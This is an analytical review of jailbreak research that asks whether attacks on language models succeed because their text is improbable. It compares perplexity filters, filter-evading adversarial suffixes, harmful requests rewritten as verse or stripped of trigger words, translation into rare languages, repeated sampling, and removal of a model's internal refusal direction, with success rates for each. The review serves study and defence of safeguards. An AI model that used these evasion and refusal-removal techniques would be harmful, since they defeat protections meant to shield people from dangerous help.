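$$\text{cost} = \sum_i \left[(1-c_i)\,s(t_i) + c_i\,a\right] + \lambda \sum_i |c_{i+1}-c_i|$$

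The detector chooses the labels with the lowest total penalty. A rare surname in ordinary prose might have a surprisal of 12. If $a$ is 7 and $\lambda$ is 5, labelling it adversarial would lower the total by 5 but add 10 for two changes of label, so the surname stays normal. With the same values, if the input ends with 20 tokens whose average surprisal is 8.5 (a perplexity of about 5,000), labelling them all adversarial lowers the total by 30 and adds 5 for one change. The detector therefore flags the whole run, including any isolated predictable token in it.

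Windows and token labels solve the dilution problem, but they still work only if the attack contains a stretch of improbable text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) point out in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* that newer suffix attacks can match the whole-prompt perplexity of harmless text. These attacks may still produce spikes in some windows, but an isolated spike doesn't identify a suffix, since harmless prompts have them too. Their detector instead tracks the model's entropy, which is its uncertainty about the next token. It keeps a running total that returns to zero after an isolated spike and grows if the uncertainty stays high.

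Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested their detector with harmless prompts whose perplexity matched that of the attacks. In many earlier tests, the harmless prompts were simple and had lower perplexity than the attacks, so a filter could easily tell them apart. When the perplexities match, a filter that scores the whole prompt can do little better than guess, even if it did well with simpler harmless prompts.

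### How much depends on the threshold

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared a perplexity filter with other guardrails, external systems that check a model's inputs or outputs. They used Jain and colleagues' threshold rule, but with a different set of plain harmful requests and with Llama 2 as the scoring model. They ran nine kinds of attack against Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

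The filter let through 62% of the suffix attacks, whereas almost none got through in the 2023 trial. The filter also let through 100% of the other eight kinds of attack. These included 1,000 jailbreaks that people had posted online, prompts that another language model had written, harmful requests in Bengali, and attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

Wang and colleagues don't explain why the same rule gave such different results for suffixes, but the rule itself is a likely cause. It sets the threshold at the *highest* perplexity in a set of requests, so one oddly worded request can raise the threshold for everything. They also scored whole prompts, which exposes the filter to dilution. Their threshold was certainly lenient towards legitimate users, since the filter had the lowest false-positive rate of all the guardrails they compared when tested on harmless prompts that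 sound harmful.

A stricter threshold would have caught more suffixes but also flagged more legitimate prompts. It probably would have caught few more of the jailbreaks posted online, since most fluent prose scores well below any threshold that users would tolerate. But WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and responses, missed only 3% of those jailbreaks and 2% of the suffix attacks when given the prompts alone.

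The filter also did little to reduce successful attacks. The nine kinds of attack succeeded 23.7% of the time on average without any guardrail and 23.9% with the filter. The small rise is presumably due to chance, because some of the attacks generated new prompts for each run. Even for suffixes, where the filter flagged 38 of the 100 prompts, the number of successes fell only from 13 to 10, because most of the flagged prompts had failed against the model anyway.

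*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a similar divide in Google's tests of defences for its Gemini models. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an automated search that produced unreadable text and poorly against one that produced readable text. Both attacks were automated, so the relevant difference is whether the text is readable, not whether a person wrote it.

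### Attacks that have to pass the filter

All of these trials used attacks that weren't designed to evade the filter, but attackers adapt once they know about a filter. Jain and colleagues tried searching for suffixes that would also pass the filter, and found that the attack lost most of its effectiveness. They concluded that the search tools available in 2023 couldn't easily find suffixes that both passed the filter and jailbroke the model.

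Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, reached a different conclusion with stronger attacks. They first built a filter that doesn't rely on a neural network. An n-gram model estimates the probability of a token from how often short sequences occur in a body of text. Theirs used pairs of tokens, counted in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts, scientific papers and code:

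$$P(t_i \mid t_{i-1}) = \frac{\text{number of times } t_i \text{ follows } t_{i-1}}{\text{number of times } t_{i-1} \text{ occurs}}$$

They added one to each count so that a pair missing from the data wouldn't get a probability of zero. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and computes the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it:

$$\text{PPL}_{\text{window}} = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(t_i \mid t_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

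This model is crude but has some advantages for comparing attacks. It gives a prompt the same score whichever language model is under attack, it takes little compute, and a researcher can look up exactly which pairs made the score high. Longer sequences made the filter worse because even good prose contained too many that never occurred in the data.

Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold at 38,276, which lets through 99.9% of windows from real text. That threshold isn't comparable with the 997 used in the first trial, because a model that uses only the previous token predicts text much less accurately than GPT-2, and the average over a short window varies more than the average over a whole prompt.

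The trial used 300 harmful requests to test five attacks on ten open models. The averages below show the attack success rate without a filter, with the filter applied to the finished attacks, and with each attack required to meet the filter's threshold during development.

| Attack | No filter | Filter applied to finished attacks | Attack had to meet the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template plus a suffix from random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
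| Suffix search guided by the model's gradients | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| Readable prompts evolved by an automated search | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| Suffixes built from words the model finds likely | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Requests reworded by another language model | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The fourth column is a better guide than the third to what would happen after deployment. The filter almost eliminated the two strongest attacks in the third column, but in the fourth, the strongest attack kept most of its success and remained far more effective than the attacks designed to be readable.

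Filters that used a language model's own perplexity stopped no more attacks than the n-gram filter. In a smaller trial with 50 requests on Llama 2, the strongest attack succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time against each of three filters: the n-gram filter, a windowed filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity, and a whole-prompt version. The attack needed about 4.5 times as much computation to meet the language model's threshold as to meet the n-gram threshold. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this extra computation creates a false sense of security, because it delays the attacker without making the model more robust. A delay can still be useful, especially against an attacker with limited resources.

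A stricter threshold was more effective, but it flagged 5% of real text. At that threshold, the same attack struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2.

Even the lenient threshold could be costly for long documents. The 99.9% figure describes windows of eight tokens, and Boreiko and colleagues confirmed it on instructions that averaged about 30 tokens. Suppose a pasted report contained 200 separate windows, each with an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold. The chance that at least one would do so is

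$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

Windows in real documents aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, a filter that flags a prompt for a single strange window will tend to flag long prompts more often than short ones.

The trial also gives limited evidence on whether strange text causes jailbreaks to succeed. Without a filter, the two attacks with the strangest text had the highest success rates, as the causal claim predicts. But the attacks differ in many other ways, including how directly they optimise for a harmful answer and whether they wrap the request in a template. The strongest attack also kept most of its success when it was constrained to produce less strange text. On Llama 2, the median perplexity of its suffixes under the n-gram model fell more than 300-fold, from about 12 million to 36,000, while its success rate fell from 82% to 63%. On Llama 3.1,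 the same constraint lowered the success rate only from 97% to 96%.

These suffixes were still very odd. Their median of 36,000 is only just below the threshold, and nearly all real text scores lower. So the result shows that *extreme* strangeness was mostly unnecessary, but not that ordinary prose would have worked as well. Llama 2's drop also may not be entirely due to the loss of strangeness, because the constraint left the search with fewer strings to choose from, and some of the excluded strings may have been effective for other reasons.

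### The August 2026 audit

The perplexity filter in *Breaking the Assumptions* flagged none of 3,000 records, although 346 jailbreaks succeeded. The audit used much newer models than the earlier trials. It ran six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters on a local workstation, without any company's moderation system. The prompts came from Reddit, Discord, code repositories and academic papers, and the researchers wrote some themselves.

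The 3,000 records are in effect only about 100 separate results, all negative. They come from 100 prompts, each combined with six models and five thresholds. A filter that reads only the prompt should give the same result whichever model receives the prompt afterwards, and a prompt that doesn't reach the lowest threshold can't reach the others. A hundred negative results are still strong evidence of a low catch rate. If the filter caught 3% of such prompts, the chance of no detections in 100 would be only about 5%.

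It's less clear what the filter measured. The researchers define perplexity in the usual way but describe their implementation as a "token-ratio detector" with a sliding window of 10 tokens and thresholds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. These thresholds can't be on the scale that Alon and Kamfonas used, where ordinary text would routinely exceed 10. They presumably apply to the ratio of a window's perplexity to some baseline, but the audit doesn't define the ratio or name the model that computed the probabilities. If the baseline came from the rest of the prompt, a prompt that was equally strange throughout could pass, because no window would stand out.

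The researchers didn't report running the audit's detector on suffix attacks, which it should have caught, so a bug that kept it from flagging anything could have produced the same result. The failure to detect fluent jailbreaks is still believable, because Alon and Kamfonas found it too, as did Wang and colleagues. The researchers also conclude that the jailbreaks scored at or below the range of harmless text, so that no threshold could work, but they report neither the scores nor a test on harmless prompts.

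*Breaking the Assumptions* reports that a token-ratio heuristic "filtered" another 803 records (27%) without any above-threshold signal. It is unclear from the audit whether "filtered" means that the heuristic blocked these prompts or let them through. If it blocked them, the defence as a whole stopped over a quarter of the attempts, and the headline of zero detections describes only one part of it. The heuristic is also difficult to distinguish from the perplexity filter, because the audit calls that filter a token-ratio detector too.

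The success rates don't resolve this either. A filter that never blocks a prompt should change them only by chance. Yet Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24% of the prompts without the filter and 11% with it, while Google's Gemma 4 went from 0% to 5%. Blocking by the heuristic might explain the fall for Phi-4 but not the rise for Gemma 4. Perhaps the researchers sampled new responses for the filter trial, or the automatic judge scored similar responses differently.

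The results also depend on the choice of models. Without any defence, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100 prompts, while IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56. Two-thirds of the filter records therefore come from models that refused every prompt even without a filter. Going by the per-model rates, Granite 4.1 and Phi-4 account for 315 of the 346 successes. That total can count the same prompt and model up to five times, once for each threshold, so there were only about 69 successes per threshold on average.

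The overall success rate of 11.5% therefore describes none of the six models well. The audit suggests that switching from Granite 4.1 to one of the four resistant models would protect someone running a local model from prompts like these far better than adding a perplexity filter. This may not hold for new attacks, because the prompts came mostly from public sources and developers could have trained the resistant models on some of them.

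### Detection results and the question of cause

These trials show that a perplexity filter catches unreadable suffixes if its threshold is strict enough and it scores short stretches of text. It misses nearly all fluent jailbreaks, and attackers who know about it can adjust their suffixes to pass. A high score is therefore better evidence of how someone produced a prompt than of whether the prompt is dangerous. It can still be useful as one signal among several, since ordinary requests don't contain 20-token strings of gibberish, but short phrases, code and text in other languages can also score high.

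These trials can't show why the jailbreaks work. Collections of jailbreaks have the same selection effect as suffix searches, because people mostly keep the prompts that seem effective.

The first trial also did not record whether its prompts worked, so it could not have detected even a strong relationship between perplexity and success.

When researchers recorded success rates, the same text often had very different effects on different models. In the trial by Jain and colleagues, suffix attacks succeeded 96% of the time on Guanaco and 4% of the time on ChatGLM. The filters flagged nearly all of the prompts for both models, so high perplexity alone doesn't make an attack succeed. The program had optimised the suffixes on Guanaco and Vicuna, which suggests that they worked partly because they fitted those models.

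In the audit, the same 100 fluent prompts obtained harmful help from Granite 4.1 more than half the time but never from four other undefended models. A given scoring model assigns each prompt the same perplexity whichever model receives it, so that score can't explain why the models responded differently. Differences in safety training might explain it, as with the role-play prompt that often worked on GPT-4 but never on Claude.

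Comparing strange attacks with fluent ones inside a collection doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the two groups differ in many other ways. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, suffix attacks succeeded 13% of the time against Llama 3, while a fluent multi-turn attack succeeded 91% of the time. The multi-turn attack could also revise its approach after each answer over several turns, so the gap doesn't show that fluency causes success.

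## Experiments that keep the request and change its wording

Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by writing one harmful request in two ways, sending both to the same model and comparing the responses. They have tried this with verse, neutral vocabulary, rare languages and random noise. Verse and neutral vocabulary raised success rates sharply on most models. But these rewrites changed several features of the text at once, and the researchers who tested them didn't measure surprisal.

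### What the two versions must share

Suppose a researcher sends $n$ requests to a model, each once in prose and once in verse. Let $n_{\text{gain}}$ be the number of requests that succeed only in verse, and $n_{\text{loss}}$ the number that succeed only in prose. The average effect of the rewrite is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{n_{\text{gain}} - n_{\text{loss}}}{n}$$

Requests with the same outcome in both versions add nothing to the measured difference, so an easy topic can't create a difference on its own. The researcher also chooses the wording, whereas a collection of attacks contains the wording attackers chose to keep. Paired rewriting is therefore the closest practical design to a causal experiment.

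The formula gives the effect of the whole rewrite. Researchers can attribute that effect to improbability only if both versions ask for the same thing in the same detail, at about the same length and with equally explicit words. The rewrite must not add a second task or a fictional setting. Both versions also need the same number of tries, and the judge must be equally accurate on the responses to each. Finally, researchers must measure the surprisal instead of judging by eye how odd the text looks.

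No pair can meet all of these conditions exactly, because changing the surprisal means changing the words. A researcher could instead write many versions of each request and estimate the separate contributions statistically. For version $j$ of request $i$:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{complies})}{1 - P(\text{complies})} = \alpha_i + \beta s_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij} + \delta \ell_{ij}$$

$\alpha_i$ reflects how readily the model helps with request $i$, $s_{ij}$ is the version's average surprisal, $w_{ij}$ is its number of explicit harmful words, and $\ell_{ij}$ is its length. If the causal claim is true, $\beta$ should be clearly above zero. Icaro Lab's two studies of verse did not estimate $\beta$.

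### Harmful requests in verse

Bisconti and colleagues ran their poetry study in two parts, on 25 models from nine companies. The first part used 20 hand-written poems in English and Italian, each a short scene ending in one explicit instruction on a subject such as weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. The 62% success rate comes from this part and is based on one response from each model to each poem. The researchers reported no results for prose versions of these requests, so the figure doesn't show how much the verse contributed.

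The second part compared verse with a prose baseline, using 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, turned each prompt into verse in a single pass, with five of the hand-written poems as style examples. Averaged over the 25 models, the success rate rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse. Each model received each version once, so extra attempts can't explain the increase.

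The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Benchmark prompts in prose | Same prompts in verse | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.8% | 76.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.2% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.9% | 55.4% | 90% |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | 34.4% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 6.1% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3% | 0.6% | 10% |

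Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful help less often when the benchmark prompts were in verse, although the paper's title calls the attack universal. Each poem in the last column counts for five percentage points, so small gaps between models mean little. The hand-written poems succeeded more often than DeepSeek-R1's on most models, but they contained different requests, so this doesn't show that people write more effective poems.

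Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the smaller models gave harmful help less often: 6.1% for GPT-5, 3.7% for the mini version and 1.5% for nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to work out the request behind a metaphor. That would fit Wei and colleagues' results with ciphers.

Other rewrites also have a large effect on this benchmark. When MLCommons applied a set of existing jailbreak techniques to its prompts, the success rate rose from 20% to 40% under its own judge. Verse produced a larger increase, 35 points compared with 20, but the comparison is rough because the judges differed.

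Part of the increase in the poetry study may come from its judges. All three judge models were among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote the verses. Verse is also harder to judge, because the judge must decide whether an answer written in metaphor would help anyone do harm. The human labels partly address these concerns, but the rubric didn't require usable instructions, so the increase in *usable* help could still be smaller than 35 points.

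### Were the verses improbable?

Bisconti and colleagues did not measure surprisal or perplexity, so the explanation their lab gave WIRED, that poems are low-probability sequences, is an assumption.

The assumption is doubtful for the 1,200 automatic conversions, because models tend to write predictable poems. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Mistral's Ministral models opened 17% of theirs with the same three words. The most common 1% of content words made up between 46% and 62% of all word occurrences, counting each word once per poem, compared with 25% in a collection of published human poems. This comparison is only approximate, because the human collection is much smaller and covers a different mix of forms. The 16 models also didn't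 include DeepSeek-R1. Still, poems that reuse a few stock words and openings are probably easier to predict than a good human poem.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse conversions, and they raised the attack success rate on DeepSeek-R1 itself from 13% to 68%. The three DeepSeek models together reached 72%, the highest of any company. A model usually gives its own output a fairly high probability, because it generates text by picking tokens that it rates as reasonably probable. If improbability weakened refusal, one might therefore expect these verses to work poorly on DeepSeek-R1. Their success is only weak evidence against this explanation, since DeepSeek's safety training may simply be easier to get around.

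The other part of the assumption is that figurative language is improbable. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* tested this on 15,155 metaphorical words from fiction, news, academic writing and conversation, which people had rated for novelty. The strongest correlation between a word's surprisal and its rating was 0.42, from the smallest version of GPT-2, and it explains about 18% of the variation in the ratings. Giving the model the rest of the sentence before it scored the word raised the correlation to 0.50, which still leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained. Correlations were weaker for larger models, at 0.31 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

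Even this correlation may come partly from rare words. One of the smaller datasets controls for that by using each of 104 words in both a conventional and a novel metaphor. The smallest GPT-2's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.64 on this dataset, and the best of ten models reached 0.75. So novel metaphors tend to have higher surprisal than conventional ones, but the reverse is often true for individual pairs. Most metaphors also aren't novel. Only 353 of the 15,155 words (2.3%) passed the threshold for novelty, and the rest were closer to "attacking" an argument, which few people notice is a metaphor.

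The study also measured the perplexity of different genres, one sentence at a time. Under the smallest GPT-2, academic writing had a perplexity of 73, news 89, fiction 108 and everyday conversation 134. If improbability alone weakened refusal, a harmful request should succeed more often when written as everyday conversation than as fiction. The 20 hand-written poems may still have had high perplexity, but someone would have to measure it.

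### Taking the poems apart

In a May 2026 follow-up, Sorokoletova and colleagues examined one model, Qwen3-14B, more closely. They gave it the AILuminate prompts in prose and in verse written by DeepSeek-R1, and had people check the automatic judges' labels. The model gave harmful help on 125 of 1,197 prose prompts (10.4%) and 563 of 1,200 verse prompts (46.9%).

But the pairs differ in more than style. The verses are on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. In their published instructions, the researchers also told DeepSeek-R1 to mask the original request, draw out the harm and ask for practical guidance. Bisconti and colleagues had described their conversion as faithful and said it forbade adding to the harmful content. If they used the same instructions, some of the verses in both studies may ask for more than the original prompts did. For example, a prompt that asked only for an opinion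 might have become a request for instructions. That could raise the success rate even if the verse form had no effect, because a response that wasn't a refusal would be more likely to contain something harmful.

A smaller set in the same study shows almost no effect. It has 20 pairs covering the same four risk areas as the hand-written poems, and people labelled the responses. Seven of the verse versions and six of the prose versions obtained harmful help. With so few pairs, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −24 to +34 percentage points, so the set can't rule out an effect of verse. Six successes in prose is surprisingly high, since at the main dataset's rate of 10.4%, six or more in 20 would happen only about 1% of the time. Qwen3-14B evidently helps with many of these requests in plain prose, so the lack of a prose baseline for the original 20 poems is a bigger problem.

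To find out which features of the poems cause jailbreaks, Sorokoletova and colleagues edited 30 pairs of poems and prose by hand. They removed one poetic device at a time, such as alliteration, rhyme, metre or imagery, from the poems and added the same device to the prose. They then tried combinations of devices. If a device causes jailbreaks, the model should refuse once it is removed from the poem and comply once it is added to the prose.

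No single poetic device consistently changed the outcome. On average, an edit changed it in about 16% of cases in each direction. In one example, the poem still worked as a jailbreak without several of its metrical devices, and the model refused only when nearly all of the poetry was gone. Adding or removing purely figurative passages made no difference in the published examples.

After the researchers removed rhyme from 30 successful poems, the model refused 5 of them, and after they added rhyme to 30 prose requests it had refused, it gave harmful answers to 7. They examined those seven and found that the model had stopped refusing because explicit harmful words were missing, not because the lines rhymed. They had replaced those words with milder synonyms to make the rhymes work.

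One test put the explicit words from the prose into the poems and took them out of the prose. This changed the outcomes, but swapping in moderately neutral terms did not. The paper gives no success rates for this test, so the size of the effect is unknown. It also reports no control edits, such as replacing a few harmless words with other harmless words. The 30 pairs seem to be ones where the verse succeeded and the prose failed, and some borderline cases would probably flip after any edit. An average of 16% may therefore be mostly noise.

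Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that literary jailbreaks combine an irregular style with the avoidance of explicit words. Their evidence is better for the avoidance of explicit words, because they found a specific change of vocabulary that altered outcomes. Their case for accumulated irregularity rests mainly on the fact that no single stylistic device explained the results.

The researchers also recorded Qwen3-14B's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one, while the model generated the first 50 tokens of each response. They averaged the weights for each combination of three stages of the response, four groups of layers and six kinds of prompt token, such as figurative words, technical terms and punctuation, which gave 72 numbers per prompt. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict either the format of the prompt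 or the safety of the response from these averages.

| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5% | about 50% |
| Harmful or safe response, prose only | 67.3% | 50% |
| Harmful or safe response, verse only | 65.8% | 53% |

The model's attention therefore carries plenty of information about format but only a little about whether the jailbreak will work. The format result is weaker than it looks because the probe relied most on the punctuation category, which includes the line breaks found throughout verse. Longer prompts also spread attention over more tokens, so the probe could have been detecting length. Still, the contrast is evidence against the simple explanation that the model fails to refuse because it doesn't recognise verse. More complex classifiers did no better at predicting safety, which suggests that the information lies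 elsewhere in the model. Sorokoletova and colleagues point to the parts that process the output of attention, where other researchers have looked for a refusal direction.

### Odd style or missing trigger words

A model might refuse a harmful request mainly because the request contains words that the model learned to associate with refusal during safety training. Rewriting the request as verse tends to remove those words, because a poet, or a model imitating one, replaces blunt terms with images. If jailbreaks succeed more often after such a rewrite, the increase could have little to do with how unusual the input is.

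In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests in prose, replacing trigger words with neutral ones while keeping the harmful intent and the details. Across ten models, the average attack success rate rose from 3.9% to 87.5% on AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests. On two other sets, it rose from 10.6% to 79.1% and from 3.5% to 88.1%.

These increases are larger than the increase from verse, and they don't seem to require strange language. But the rewrites also moved requests into fictional settings, such as a game world, whenever real people or institutions might act as triggers. Fiction is itself a well-known jailbreak technique, and the paper doesn't report how well neutral words work without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the responses, though it applied a stricter standard to the rewritten requests,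 counting a response only if it was practical as well as unsafe.

An experiment that separated style from vocabulary would have four conditions. The existing results fill them unevenly:

| | Explicit harmful words | Neutral or figurative words |
|---|---|---|
| **Prose** | 10.4% on Qwen3-14B | 79% to 88% on average over ten other models, often in fictional settings |
| **Verse** | Refusals returned in a test on 30 pairs, with no rate reported | 46.9% on Qwen3-14B |

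The table is closer to what we would expect if missing trigger words were the main cause, with high rates in both rows of the right-hand column. If strangeness were the main cause, the verse row should have high rates in both columns. The numbers come from different models, requests and judges, so they are not conclusive. One team could fill in all four cells with few resources, using the same requests on the same model.

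Golchin and Wetter also found that the standard requests are unusually blunt and repetitive. After they removed near-duplicates, only 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests remained. Many of the requests repeat the same phrases, including ones that openly state a wish to avoid getting caught. Developers have had years to train models on requests like these, so a low success rate for the "plain" version may partly reflect how familiar its wording is. If so, almost any rewrite would look effective, because it moves the request away from phrases the model has learned to refuse. This supports the view that jailbreaks work because they are unusual, if "unusual" means unlike the safety-training data, but a request can differ from that data and still be ordinary English.

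Icaro Lab has since tested other styles. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful prompts as folktale-like stories, bureaucratic documents, fragmentary texts, theological debates and stream-of-consciousness memoirs. Across 31 models, the plain prompts succeeded 3.8% of the time, while the rewrites' success rates ranged from 36.8% for the memoirs to 64.7% for the theological debates. Stream of consciousness isn't the most conventional of these styles, so the success rates don't seem to follow how improbable the text is, though the researchers didn't measure perplexity here either.

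Each of these prompts also included a task, such as interpreting the text or translating it into modern terms. Galisai and colleagues added the tasks to create competing objectives, the second cause that Wei and colleagues proposed. The plain prompts had no such tasks, so the benchmark can't show how much of the effect comes from style. It is still useful for finding weak models, since Anthropic's models gave harmful help in 17% of cases while several companies' models exceeded 65%.

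### Translation into rare languages

Translation looks like a cleaner test, since a good translation keeps the meaning and leaves out the metaphors. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, 2023) examines harmful requests in languages with relatively little text available for training. It became a standard example of safety training failing to carry over to unfamiliar input.

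Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, re-measured the attack in October 2026. They translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three small open models and translated the responses back into English. An attack could succeed in any of the four languages. They then applied three judging procedures:

| Judging procedure | Successes out of 150 | Rate |
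|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching: no listed refusal phrase appears | 144 | 96.0% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 94 | 62.7% |
| A language model that checks for a specific, convincing answer | 4 | 2.7% |

Translation was the best of eight attacks by the first measure and the worst by the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it doesn't answer the request.

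By the third measure, translation made these models safer. The same requests in plain English, with one try each, succeeded in 12 of 150 cases (8%), all on Vicuna. Translation cut the success rate on Vicuna from 24% to 6%, even though each translated request had four chances to succeed.

This doesn't refute the 2023 result. GPT-4 was much more capable than these three small models, which probably understand Zulu or Guarani poorly, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled with Base64. Newer and larger models understand more languages, so the danger could grow unless safety training covers those languages too.

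Translation also can't separate two meanings of "unusual". Zulu is improbable under a model that has seen little of it, and it is probably rare in safety training too. Translation also removes the English trigger words. A high success rate with a strict judge would show that refusal had failed to carry over, but not which of these differences was responsible. A rare language is even less useful as a warning sign, because most people who write in Zulu do so simply because they speak it.

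The other attacks in the comparison don't clearly show whether strange prompts work better, because the ranking depends on the judge. By the third measure, fluent prompts that use persuasion succeeded in 79 of 150 cases (53%) and machine-made suffixes in 40 (27%). By the second, persuasion succeeded in 10 cases (7%) and suffixes in 32 (21%). The persuasive prompts also had an advantage, since each request got five versions, and the model that wrote them was the judge for the third measure.

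### Random changes and repeated tries

The high success rates of Best-of-N jailbreaking reflect both its random changes to the prompt and the number of tries. Sending the unchanged request equally often controls for the number of tries.

Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 plain requests 100 times at an ordinary temperature setting. According to the judge that checks for a specific, convincing answer, none of the requests had succeeded when tried once, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries. The wording was the same every time, so its strangeness can't explain the increase.

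A 0.7% chance of success on each independent try is enough to produce this result, because the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is then $1 - 0.993^{100}$, or about 50%. Judging errors accumulate in the same way, so a judge that wrongly passed 0.7% of failed responses would also produce a 50% success rate. Such errors are probably not the main explanation here, since an informal reading of the responses put the rate at about 42%. Keyword matching gave a rate of 100%, partly because some responses were incoherent and so contained no refusal.

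*Escaping Alignment* separates two ways to spend a budget of tries. An attacker can create $N$ variations of a request and sample $M$ responses to each. If variation $a$ succeeds with probability $p_a$ on a single try, and the bar denotes an average over variations, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - \left(\overline{(1-p_a)^M}\right)^N$$

Changing the wording can help even if strange wordings are no better on average. Suppose half of all possible wordings of a request succeed on 2% of tries and the other half never succeed. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen wording 100 times has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who sends 100 different wordings once each has a 63% chance. The average success rate per try is 1% in both cases. The second attacker does better only because their success doesn't depend on a single choice of wording, and the same would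 be true if all the wordings were fluent.

The experiments in *Escaping Alignment* can't show whether adding strangeness raises the average success rate. Most of them added random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's tokens, which produces inputs that don't correspond to any text and so have no ordinary perplexity. The study also tuned the noise for each model so that the typical success rate fell between 1% and 5%. Measuring the effect of strangeness would require increasing the noise in steps, keeping the number of tries fixed, and checking whether the success rate per try rises before the noise makes the request unintelligible to the model.

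## What happens to refusal inside the model

Researchers have found signals inside the model that refusal depends on. Both gibberish suffixes and readable jailbreaks weaken these signals, but no published study appears to have tested whether a prompt's surprisal causes the weakening.

### Finding a refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds to the activations for each token. Researchers look for directions in activation space that correspond to something the model does.

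The standard method for refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations $\mathbf{h}(x)$ in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \in \text{harmful}} \mathbf{h}(x) - \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \in \text{harmless}} \mathbf{h}(x)$$

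They repeated this at every layer and for each of the template tokens, the fixed tokens that a chat system inserts between the user's request and the model's reply. From the resulting directions, they kept the one that best controlled refusal on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions.

A difference between two averages is only a correlation, since harmful and harmless instructions differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in how the model responds. To test causation, the researchers changed the activations while the model was running. They either added the direction or removed it:

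$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{h})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1. For example, if $\mathbf{h} = (2, 3)$ and $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the component of $\mathbf{h}$ along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is 3.6. Removing it leaves $(-0.16, 0.12)$, which is perpendicular to $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$.

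Arditi and colleagues did this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer many harmful requests that they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

Removing the direction didn't disable refusal completely. In one test, the researchers removed it permanently through an equivalent edit to the models' weights. The edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful help on 79.9% of requests without its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and on 22.6% with the prompt. Some of this model's refusals therefore seem to have another source. Arditi and colleagues say they don't know what the direction represents, and that it could stand for harm or danger instead of refusal.

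These interventions show that changing the direction changes refusal. To find out whether jailbreaks work this way, researchers have to measure an actual attack's effect on the direction.

### What a working suffix does

Arditi and colleagues made that measurement for one adversarial suffix on the smallest of their models, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions in three versions: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a newly drawn random suffix of the same length. For each version they computed the cosine similarity between the activations and the refusal direction, which is higher when the two point in more similar directions. The similarity was very high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

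This experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to controlling for strangeness. Randomly drawn text is about as improbable as text gets, so if strangeness were enough to suppress the refusal signal, the random suffixes should have suppressed it too. However, the researchers tested only one adversarial suffix on one model. They also matched the suffixes by length rather than surprisal, and compared an internal signal rather than how often the model complied.

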